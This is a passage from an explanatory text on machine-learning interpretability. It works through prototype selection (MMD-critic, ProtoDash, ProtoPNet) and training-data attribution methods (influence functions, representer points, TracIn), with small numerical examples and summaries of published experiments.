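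| Value | Average similarity to the data | MMD² if it is the only prototype | f, with 2 as the prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The best single prototype is 2, because it has a neighbour on each side. Of the rest, 10 has the largest witness value, so it is the criticism.

Comparing every possible set of prototypes is impossible for a real data set, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand. MMD-critic instead uses a greedy search, which adds one prototype at a time, always the one that lowers the discrepancy most. If an analyst asks for two prototypes in the small example, the search adds the value 10 as the second, which lowers the squared discrepancy to 0.125 (adding 1 or 3 would give 0.25). The criticisms are then 1 and 3. The same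 value can therefore be a prototype or a criticism, depending on how many prototypes the analyst requests. Kim and colleagues left the choice of that number to future work.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of its objective. One condition is very strict. If every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, no two different examples may have a similarity above 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), according to a summary of the proof by Kim and colleagues. This limit is 1/85 for four examples and about one billionth for a thousand. A narrow enough Gaussian kernel satisfies the condition, but it treats almost every pair of examples as unrelated, which defeats the purpose of summarizing the data. The search may still work well with a more useful kernel, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

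MMD-critic also adds a diversity term to its search for criticisms. The term is log det K, where K is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. It is 0 if the criticisms are unrelated and falls without limit as any two become identical. Suppose the data also include 11. The best single prototype is still 2, and the witness value is 0.3 at both 10 and 11 and −0.2 at 1 and 3. Without the diversity term, the search would choose 10 and 11, although the second adds little to the first. Their absolute witness values sum to 0.6, and the diversity term of ln 0.75, or −0.29, reduces this total to 0.31. The total for 10 and 1 is 0.5, so MMD-critic chooses that pair or an equivalent one, such as 10 and 3.

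The value 1 is a criticism because the prototype right next to it makes that region look more crowded than it is. A user who assumes that every criticism is a rare exception would misread this one.

All these results depend on the kernel. For handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues compared raw pixels. For the dogs, they compared lists of 2,048 numbers that a trained neural network had computed from each photograph, so the exceptions were unusual by that network's measurements.

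### What the pilot study can show

Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. In their test, each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to say which group a new image belonged to. The groups appeared as 100 images per species, as prototypes, as prototypes with criticisms, or as a random selection. The last three used equal numbers of images.

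| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

Only four people took part, all men. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, so the table is based on 72 answers. If these were split evenly, each percentage comes from about 18 answers, and adding criticisms to prototypes produced about two more correct answers. One participant who already knew foxes could account for that. The advantage of prototypes over random images is also fragile, at about four answers.

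A study this small can show that the task is workable and suggest what to test next, but it can't establish that criticisms help. One participant commented that criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes, which is a plausible reason why they might help. Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned a larger one. The pilot tested whether people understood a data set, since the right answer was the animal's actual group and not a classifier's prediction.

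One conference reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper noted that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another thought the search for criticisms resembled ordinary outlier detection and objected that the paper included no comparison with an outlier detection method.

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) ran a similar task on a larger scale, with 1,600 valid answers, and did not reproduce the pilot's large gains. Participants were right 53.2% of the time with six MMD-critic prototypes per class, 50.6% with three prototypes and three criticisms, and 49.8% with six random images. Each average has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so these differences could all be due to chance. Adding criticisms helped only with Stock and Cisse's own selection method, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.1%, although they wrote that it always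 helps.

### ProtoDash: weights and a second data set

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, even if one represents half of the data and another only a small part. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight of zero or more and sets the weights to minimize the discrepancy.

Given the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, ProtoDash first selects 2 and gives it a weight of 0.5. It then adds the example where a weighted version of the witness function is highest. This is 10, where the function equals 0.25, compared with 0.125 at 1 and 3. The final weights are 0.5 for 2 and 0.25 for 10, so a reader can see that 2 represents more of the data. The squared discrepancy is 0.0625, half its value when the same two prototypes have equal weights.

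ProtoDash doesn't need a separate search for criticisms. Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggest using the prototypes with the lowest weights, or the examples farthest from all the prototypes. In the small example, 10 would be both a prototype and the natural criticism.

The selection step is fast because it needs only one number per candidate. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, recalculates the best weights for every candidate before choosing one, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues found that the two versions gave almost indistinguishable results in practice. They also removed the strict condition on similarities, so their guarantee holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. However, the guaranteed share of the optimum now varies with the data instead of being fixed at 63%.

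ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another. A bank could use it to find the past borrowers who best represent this month's applicants. If even the best selection left a large discrepancy, the bank would know that its records cover the new applicants poorly.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. As they gradually changed the target data from a mixture of digits to a single digit, ProtoDash selected more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. They also compared 40 public health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, linking each to the questionnaires that represented it best. They interpreted one link as evidence that early childhood affects income and cited a separate study that supported this interpretation. The link shows only that answers to one questionnaire resemble answers to the other,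 so it can suggest a cause to investigate but can't establish one.

If the target data set contains just one applicant, the first prototype ProtoDash selects is the most similar past borrower. The output is then a list of neighbours for that applicant rather than a summary.

### Which prototypes explain a prediction

Researchers use the word "prototype" for data summaries, for the examples nearest to an input, and for the learned reference points inside some neural networks. Only some of these explain a single prediction.

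A data summary does not explain a single prediction, since it is the same for every applicant who asks for an explanation. It can still reveal a fault in a model if the model's behaviour determines which examples appear in the summary. Stock and Cisse altered images in tiny steps designed to change a network's classification. They used images that kept their label after ten steps as prototypes and images that lost it after one step as criticisms.

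For the class "basketball", about 53% of the training images showed at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. The figures were 78% and 44% among the prototypes, and about 20% and 90% among the criticisms. Stock and Cisse then found pairs of similar photographs on the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled the pictures of black people "basketball" and gave the others different labels. This is the best case for prototypes and criticisms as a diagnostic tool, because they suggested a specific fault and a direct test supported it. The result concerns the network's general behaviour, though, and doesn't explain why it labelled any one picture as it did.

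The nearest examples to an input do concern a single case. Poché and colleagues classify them as local explanations and describe how much depends on the definition of "nearest". The loan applicant with a high income, no default and no guarantor has three types of nearest neighbour, apart from people with identical features, and each type differs in one feature. The model approves the one with a guarantor but refuses the one with a default and the one with a low income. A list of neighbours that mixes approvals and refusals would confuse the applicant more than it helped.

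Researchers can tie the neighbours more closely to the model by measuring distance in a hidden layer, or by giving more weight to features that have more effect on the model's predictions. The COLE method calculates feature scores for every example and retrieves those with the most similar scores. Poché and colleagues note that no approach has proved clearly best, and that people may misunderstand why two examples count as similar. For example, a person shown two round, red objects may assume that the colour matters when the model uses only the shape.

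Even a well-chosen neighbour usually has no part in the calculation it is supposed to explain. A nearest-neighbour classifier is the exception, since it predicts by looking up similar cases. For most other models, someone adds the neighbours afterwards as an analogy. Influence functions select training examples by their estimated effect on the model, so an influential example need not resemble the input.

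Networks with built-in prototypes are meant to close this gap between the examples and the calculation.

### ProtoPNet: classifying by comparison

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. They compare this to how a birdwatcher might justify an identification by saying that the bird's head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. They argue that explanations fitted to an already trained network don't show how it makes its decisions, whereas ProtoPNet uses its comparisons to make the prediction. Maps of a network's attention show which parts of an image it uses, but not which known cases those parts resemble.

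ProtoPNet begins as an ordinary image network. It converts a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one region. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell in the grid, at distance d, and calculates a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).

The score is close to 0 when d is large and rises as d shrinks. The small constant ε keeps it finite. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

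For each species, the final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights, the two heads alone would give the clay-coloured sparrow 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 points and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and all 2,000 scores can contribute to the result. A display of the few strongest matches therefore shows only part of the sum, though every match it shows is used in the calculation.

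Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the prototypes and the image representation together by minimizing classification errors and two other terms. The cluster cost pulls at least one region of each image toward a prototype of its own species, and the separation cost pushes the image's regions away from the prototypes of other species. A prototype for one sparrow species should therefore capture something that other sparrows lack.

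After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that can't be viewed as a picture. The second stage replaces it with the closest region from a training image of the same species, so that a user can see a real piece of a photograph. An earlier prototype network needed a separate component to draw its prototypes, and this component failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much replacing the prototypes can lower the score for the correct species, provided that the prototypes move only a short distance. The third stage readjusts the weights in the final layer.

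Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same networks without prototypes, and several ProtoPNets combined matched some of the best deep models of the time. Of the methods called prototype methods, ProtoPNet has the strongest claim to explain a single prediction.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The claim depends on what "looks like" means. ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers computed by a deep network, while a person compares two pieces of photographs. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanation works only if regions with a high similarity score look alike to a person, and regions that look alike to a person have a high score. They designed two experiments, one to break each condition, and ran both on three ProtoPNets trained to identify birds.

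In the first experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then searched for a slight change to the pixels, at most 8 levels on a scale of 255, that would move the match elsewhere. In one case, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. The changes made the explanations absurd, but a person could not see them and the network still identified all the altered birds correctly.

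The second experiment needed no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a data set combined pictures from two sources. The trained network found strong, sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs of those species. The similarity scores dropped sharply on the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. Accuracy fell too, which suggests that the network had learned to identify the species by traces of the compression, and a user who was shown a matching wing could not have known this.

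The JPEG result is more serious because mixed sources are common in real data, and one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation is to find out whether a network relies on an accidental clue. ProtoPNet displayed the right part of the bird without revealing the clue. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that the first result is not very surprising, and small, deliberately chosen changes can mislead most neural networks.

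A defender of ProtoPNet can fairly reply that the explanation was still accurate about the calculation, since the network did match the stomach to the head prototype and the display showed that match. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of networks of this type, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The experiments don't challenge the first two reasons, but they undermine the assumption that a person can tell from looking at a prototype what it represents in the network. That assumption is essential, because a user who doesn't know why two regions match can't predict which other regions will match.

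### Attempts to close the gap

One response is to make the network's measure of similarity more stable. Hoffmann and colleagues found that ProtoPNets became more robust when trained on deliberately perturbed images or on a wider variety of altered ones. The networks also became less accurate, which weakens the original claim that prototypes could be used without reducing performance.

Another approach is to explain the similarity itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype that ProtoPNet has learned. This addresses the right problem, since a picture of a wing doesn't show whether its colour, its shape or something else produced the match. But the network then needs an explanation fitted after training, which ProtoPNet was meant to avoid.

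Later designs can also use a network that is already trained, instead of training a special one from the start. Researchers group the network's internal representations into clusters and classify new inputs by the nearest cluster. This saves much of the computing time and makes prototypes available for existing models. It doesn't by itself bring the network's measure of similarity any closer to a person's sense of it, because the clusters come from the same internal representations.

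The gap matters more when the user can't recognize a bad match. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not a head. But a doctor who hopes to learn a new sign of disease from a network's matches between medical scans can't check them this way, and may accept a match that reflects only noise from a particular scanner.

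## The case for influential training examples

Anchors, LIME and SHAP start with a finished model and describe how it treats an input. Koh and Liang objected that such methods don't explain where the model came from. They proposed tracing a prediction back through training to the examples most responsible for it, since the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, derive from the training data. Suppose the bank's anchor is "if income is high and there is no past default, approve", and a developer at the bank thinks this is too generous. The developer can't tell from the rule how to fix the model, but a list of the old loans most responsible for an approval would help, because the developer could check those records for errors or look for kinds of loan that are missing.

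Koh and Liang define a training example's responsibility for a prediction as how the prediction would change if that example had been missing from the training set. Leave-one-out retraining measures this change directly, but a bank with 50,000 past loans would have to train 50,000 more models to rank them all. Influence functions estimate the change using the one model the bank already has. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) traces influence functions to work by the statisticians Hampel and Jaeckel in the early 1970s.

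### The formula, step by step

Training chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over n examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model fits example zᵢ. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the solution moves from the original parameters, θ(0), to new ones, θ(ε).

A single Newton step estimates the size of this move. It treats the loss as a perfect bowl and jumps to the bottom, which requires the bowl's slope and its curvature. The slope of R is zero at θ(0), because θ(0) minimizes R, so the only slope comes from the extra weight. It equals ε∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H, a table of the second derivatives of R, gives the curvature. The distance to the bottom is the slope divided by the curvature, and the parameters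 move downhill:

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).

By the chain rule, the loss on a test example t changes by its own gradient times this movement. Removing z takes away its whole weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n, and the two minus signs cancel:

change in L(t) after removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that the model would do worse on t without z, so z was helpful. (Some papers flip the sign.)

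In the formula, read from right to left, ∇L(z) measures how strongly the training example pulls on the parameters, which is close to zero if the model already fits the example well. H⁻¹ determines how far the parameters move in response. If the other examples tightly constrain a parameter, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the pull has little effect. ∇L(t) measures how much the test prediction depends on the parameters that moved.

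### Why the answer differs from nearest neighbours

A simpler way to find relevant training data is to pick the examples most similar to the input. For logistic regression with labels y of 1 or −1, the influence formula contains such a similarity measure and corrects it in two ways:

(1/n) × y(t) y(z) × q(t) q(z) × x(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(z),

where x is the list of features and q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Without q and H⁻¹, all that remains is the labels and the plain product of the two feature lists, which ranks examples much as distance does. The factor q(z) gives more influence to training examples that the model fits badly. H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance of the rest of the data.

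Koh and Liang showed that both corrections matter, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many 7s in the training set made the model worse at recognizing a test 7. One was drawn so differently from the test image that including it made the model less confident the image was a 7. The plain product of two images misses these harmful examples. Pixel values are never negative, so the product isn't either, and it counts every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

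Influence can also show that two models make the same prediction in different ways. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine and the top layer of Inception, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish, then compared them on a picture of a clownfish that both classified correctly. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the clownfish picture in pixel distance. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and nearby dogs mostly hurt it, so the model was matching images superficially. For Inception, pixel distance mattered much less. The two most helpful images shared the clownfish's distinctive markings, and some other helpful images were of dogs.

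### A worked example

The values 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the previous section illustrate the formula. Let the model be a single number θ with loss ½(x − θ)², so the best θ is the mean, 4. For the value 10, the gradient is θ − x = −6, and the Hessian is 1. Extra weight ε therefore moves θ by about 6ε, and removing the value (ε = −1/4) should lower θ by 1.5. It actually lowers θ by 2, to the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

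The exact solution in this case is the curve θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function follows the tangent to this curve at ε = 0, and by ε = −1/4 the tangent and the curve differ noticeably. They differ because the Newton step used the curvature of the loss on the full data set, but removing a value also removes its share of that curvature. Only 3/4 of the curvature is left, and dividing the estimated change of 1.5 by 3/4 gives the actual change of 2.

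*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general version of this correction. In linear regression, the true change is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far its position lets it pull the fit towards itself. Each of the four values has a leverage of 1/4. In the mean of a thousand values, each would have a leverage of 1/1000, and the error would hardly matter. But an outlier in a regression can have high leverage even in a large data set, so the estimate can understate the change most for some of the examples an analyst most wants to find.

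For a test value of 2, the loss is ½(2 − 4)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the predicted change in loss from removing the training value 10 is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. That would leave a loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared error. Removing 10 actually moves θ to 2, and the loss falls by 2.

| Value removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
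| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The formula gets every sign right and ranks the three helpful values correctly. The most helpful is 1, even though 2 is identical to the test value, because 1 does more to offset the 10. But the formula gives 10 the largest effect, when removing 1 actually changes the loss more. The formula is a linear approximation meant for small changes, and removing one of only four values is a large change.

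### The match with retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth with a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually break these assumptions, so Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a logistic regression on 55,000 digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training examples, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

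The harder test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Before convergence, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and a Newton step would then move towards a maximum in those directions instead of a minimum. The researchers prevented this with damping, a standard fix that adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Across the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

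That is better than expected from the theory, but the test was easy because the network was tiny and each retraining run continued from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps rather than starting from scratch. The correlation can also be high even if every estimate is too small by the same factor. Hu and colleagues note that influence estimates can be fragile and wrong in complex models, and later tests on larger networks were less encouraging.

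The formula failed on a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner. The second derivative doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner, so the estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

### Finding faulty data

A study of hospital readmission best demonstrates the method's value. Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. A logistic regression trained on these records misclassified many children in the test set.

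They first looked for the cause in the model's coefficients. This failed because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Then they computed influence scores for one misclassified child. The four children in the training set had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next most influential patient's. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. A variant of the formula, which estimates the effect of altering a training example instead of removing it, showed that the "child" feature accounted for much of their influence.

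The researchers had planted this fault, so they knew where to look. They also compared influence with the model's overall coefficients, not with LIME or SHAP scores for the misclassified child, which might have identified the same feature. But no feature score could have shown that the model's treatment of children depended on four patients. A developer who knows this will collect more records of children instead of adjusting the model.

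In a second experiment, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a spam filter on the result. They then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. They ordered the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, which estimates how badly the filter would do on that email if it had not trained on it. This order repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. This use of the formula is practical, but it doesn't explain any particular prediction.

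Influence ranks unusual examples highly, which helps in finding errors but is a drawback when the reader is a loan applicant. An outlier has a large gradient, so it moves the parameters a long way and affects almost every prediction. At the bank, one record containing a clerk's typing error could head the list for thousands of applicants. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries contained only 4,869 different images, and on average the network gave their labels a probability of 51%.

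Barshan and colleagues address this by dividing each example's influence by a measure of how much the example changes the model as a whole. The lists then contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 93%. They consider these more intuitive explanations for an end user, while a developer looking for bad data may prefer the outliers. However, the top of the list no longer shows which example's removal would affect the prediction most.

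### Artefacts in language data

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov argue that feature scores are least useful when a prediction depends on how words relate to one another. Their example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A score for each word can't show that the model is comparing the sentences.

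They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks, inference and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. To explain the prediction the model actually made, they measured the loss against that prediction rather than the correct label. To check the influence scores, they removed the tenth of the training data that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. The scores were less informative for examples that opposed a prediction. Removing the tenth that most opposed it raised confidence by only 0.2% for sentiment and 2.0% for inference.

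In one test pair, the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". In each of the training examples that most supported this prediction, the two sentences shared many words, but none of the examples involved managers or the passive voice. In one, both sentences were "Because you're having fun". This suggests that the model relied on word overlap rather than grammar.

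To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve relating each training example's influence to its word overlap. The curve's coefficient is large when overlap is concentrated among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. It averaged about 3.3 thousandths on artificial sentence pairs built to have complete overlap and 0.65 thousandths on 50 natural pairs. It was just as high for artificial pairs where the model judged that the second sentence did not follow from the first. Earlier researchers had inferred the shortcut from how often models answered "follows", which doesn't show whether the shortcut also affects those cases.

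When the researchers inserted a "not" into the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap dropped from 3.05 to 0.53, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. The model seemed to weigh one cue against the other.

Feature scores don't provide this evidence about individual predictions, but the method can only test a shortcut that someone already suspects. Han and colleagues also caution that finding an artefact among the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, to conclude that the model exploited it.

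On the sentiment task, where a single word often determines the label, influence and word scores largely agreed. Training reviews containing the highest-scoring word tended to be influential. On the inference task, the pattern was reversed.

### Computing influence without inverting the Hessian

With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries. *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) studied a version of BERT with 14.7 million adjustable parameters, a modest number even then. Its Hessian would have more than 200 trillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

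However, the formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product s = H⁻¹∇L(t), which is a list of p numbers. Since s is the solution of Hs = ∇L(t), an algorithm can find it by repeatedly correcting a guess, as long as it can multiply H by any given list v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) showed how to calculate Hv exactly, without writing out H, using about as much computation as one gradient.

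One method starts with s = ∇L(t) and repeatedly applies

new s = old s + (∇L(t) − H × old s).

The term in brackets is the remaining error. With a single parameter, a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1/2, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. The process can diverge if the curvature is too large, so the user may have to scale down the loss first. To save time, each step estimates H from one random training example. On MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, which took 50,000 samples in total, fewer than the number of training examples.

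The algorithm computes s once for each prediction. The score of each training example z is (1/n) s · ∇L(z), which takes one gradient and one dot product to compute. An analyst therefore needs the model's parameters and gradients, the complete training set, and time to go through it. LIME and anchors need only permission to run the model, so a refused applicant or an outside auditor who can submit test applications could use them. Neither could compute influence scores, nor could a company that had bought a model without its data.

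Scoring the training set was slow. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to score 10,000 examples for a single prediction, even with two thirds of BERT's layers frozen. Guo and colleagues needed more than two hours for about 390,000 examples.

They cut this to about a minute and a half by using four processors, tuning the calculation of s, and scoring only the 1,000 training examples nearest to the input in the network's final layer. Most of the time saved came from the last step, which misses most of the influential examples. The nearest 50,000 examples included only about 60% of the most influential ones, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20%, so a search of 1,000 can find no more than about 20%. It still finds influential examples much more often than chance would.

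### Representer points

A cheaper approach replaces the counterfactual with an exact sum. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, look only at a network's last layer, which multiplies a list of internal features f by a table of weights to produce a score for each class. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Where training has converged, the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel exactly, so the weights must be a sum of contributions from the training examples. The score for a test input t is therefore

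score(t) = Σ αᵢ f(zᵢ) · f(t), with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × ∂L(zᵢ)/∂score(zᵢ).

A training example contributes a lot if its features resemble those of the input and it was hard to fit during training. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the score for a class excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

In the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10, the only feature is the constant 1. A penalty with λ = 1/2 halves the estimate from 4 to 2, and the contributions are −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 2. These add up to 2, so the 10 appears to account for the whole estimate. But if an analyst removes the 10 and retrains, the estimate falls only to 1, because the contributions of the other values change. Representer values divide up the existing output and do not measure the effect of removing an example.

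The method helped diagnose errors in a network that labels pictures of animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training pictures were among the most inhibitory. Some of these showed antelopes next to a zebra or an elephant and carried the other animal's label, so the network had learned not to label a picture "antelope" when it showed a small antelope beside something bigger. The developers could relabel such pictures or allow them more than one label.

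Representer points were also much faster. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while representer points took 0.1 seconds after a single preparation step of about seven seconds. Influence functions also returned exactly zero for every training example on more than 30% of the test images, because the loss is flat and its gradient vanishes when a network gives its answer a probability close to 1.

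Most existing networks don't meet the condition on the last layer, so Yeh and colleagues first retrain that layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 the imitation was almost perfect, but the explanation still describes a slightly different model. It also treats the features f as fixed, although the training data shaped them too. If a mislabelled picture had distorted an earlier layer, the picture's representer value would not reflect that.

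### TracIn

Influence functions and representer points both depend on training having reached a minimum. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, argue that modern networks rarely reach one, and base their method, TracIn, on what happens during training instead. In the ideal version, training uses one example at a time, and an example's influence is the total fall in the loss on the test input over the steps that used it. The influences of all the examples add up to the total fall in that loss over the whole of training.

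Nobody can keep such a record for test inputs that arrive after training, so TracIn reconstructs it from checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers routinely save along the way. For checkpoints θ₁ to θₘ with step sizes η₁ to ηₘ, the score is

TracIn(z, t) = Σ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(t, θₖ).

A step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so the product of the two gradients estimates how much that step lowers the loss on t. The formula contains no Hessian. Examples with positive scores are called proponents, and those with negative scores are called opponents.

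An example's credit depends on when it is used in training. Suppose training on the four values starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and uses 10 first. This moves θ to 1, and the loss on the test value 2 falls from 2 to 0.5, so the credit for 10 is 1.5. The gradient product, another linear approximation, gives 2. Once θ has passed 2, every step on 10 increases the test loss and lowers the credit for 10. An influence function is computed only at the final model, where 10 is harmful.

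Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage in TracIn when the training data contain duplicates. If the bank's records include the same loan twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, and an influence function would then rank both low even though together they matter. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it. An influence function, which estimates the effect of deletion, suits a developer who wants to know whether removing one record will fix a prediction, while TracIn suits one who wants to know which records the model learned from.

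"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a plausible wrong label and ranking all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the top 20% from influence functions and from representer points each contained less than half. All three methods used only the last layer. In a separate MNIST test, the gradient products had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual changes in loss at each training step.

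The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. The wrongly labelled images near the top of the list included more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients have almost vanished. The ideal version assumes that each training step uses one example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. The practical version handles batches by giving each example credit for its own gradient's contribution.

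Outliers are a problem for TracIn too. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for the opponents of a text about a Spanish president, they first removed the training examples that the model had misclassified, because these had strong effects on many different inputs. The remaining opponents were informative and included biographies of a singer who was also a politician and a musician whose father was a politician, all labeled "artist".

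### The cost on large language models

TracIn and influence functions need a separate gradient for every training example, and representer points avoid this only by ignoring most of the network. In a large language model, one such gradient can have billions of entries. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make these gradients easier to work with in two ways. In most layers, the gradient is a product of two much smaller tables, so their software can compare examples without multiplying the tables out. It can also compress each table with a random projection, which roughly preserves the comparisons between examples. With both techniques and four H200 graphics processors, they ran three attribution methods, two of which approximate the Hessian, on models with up to 110 billion parameters.

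Each of those runs scored 512 passages, or about 260,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a minute fraction of what a language model of that size learns from. The size of the model is therefore no longer the main obstacle. *Influcoder* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the amount of data, since the computation required grows with both the number of training examples and the number of predictions to explain. Developers can save the compressed gradients to disk and reuse them for later questions, as the open-source library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) does, but they must first compute a gradient for every training example.

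## Do the rules hold where they say they do?

Anchors and influence scores both rest on estimates, but an anchor is much easier to check because checking it doesn't require retraining the model. If a model is small enough to write out as a logical formula, a solver program can search all possible inputs for one that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. Researchers did this in 2019 and found such counterexamples for most anchors on four of five data sets. How much this counts against anchors depends on how a "sufficient" rule is defined.

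### Two meanings of "sufficient"

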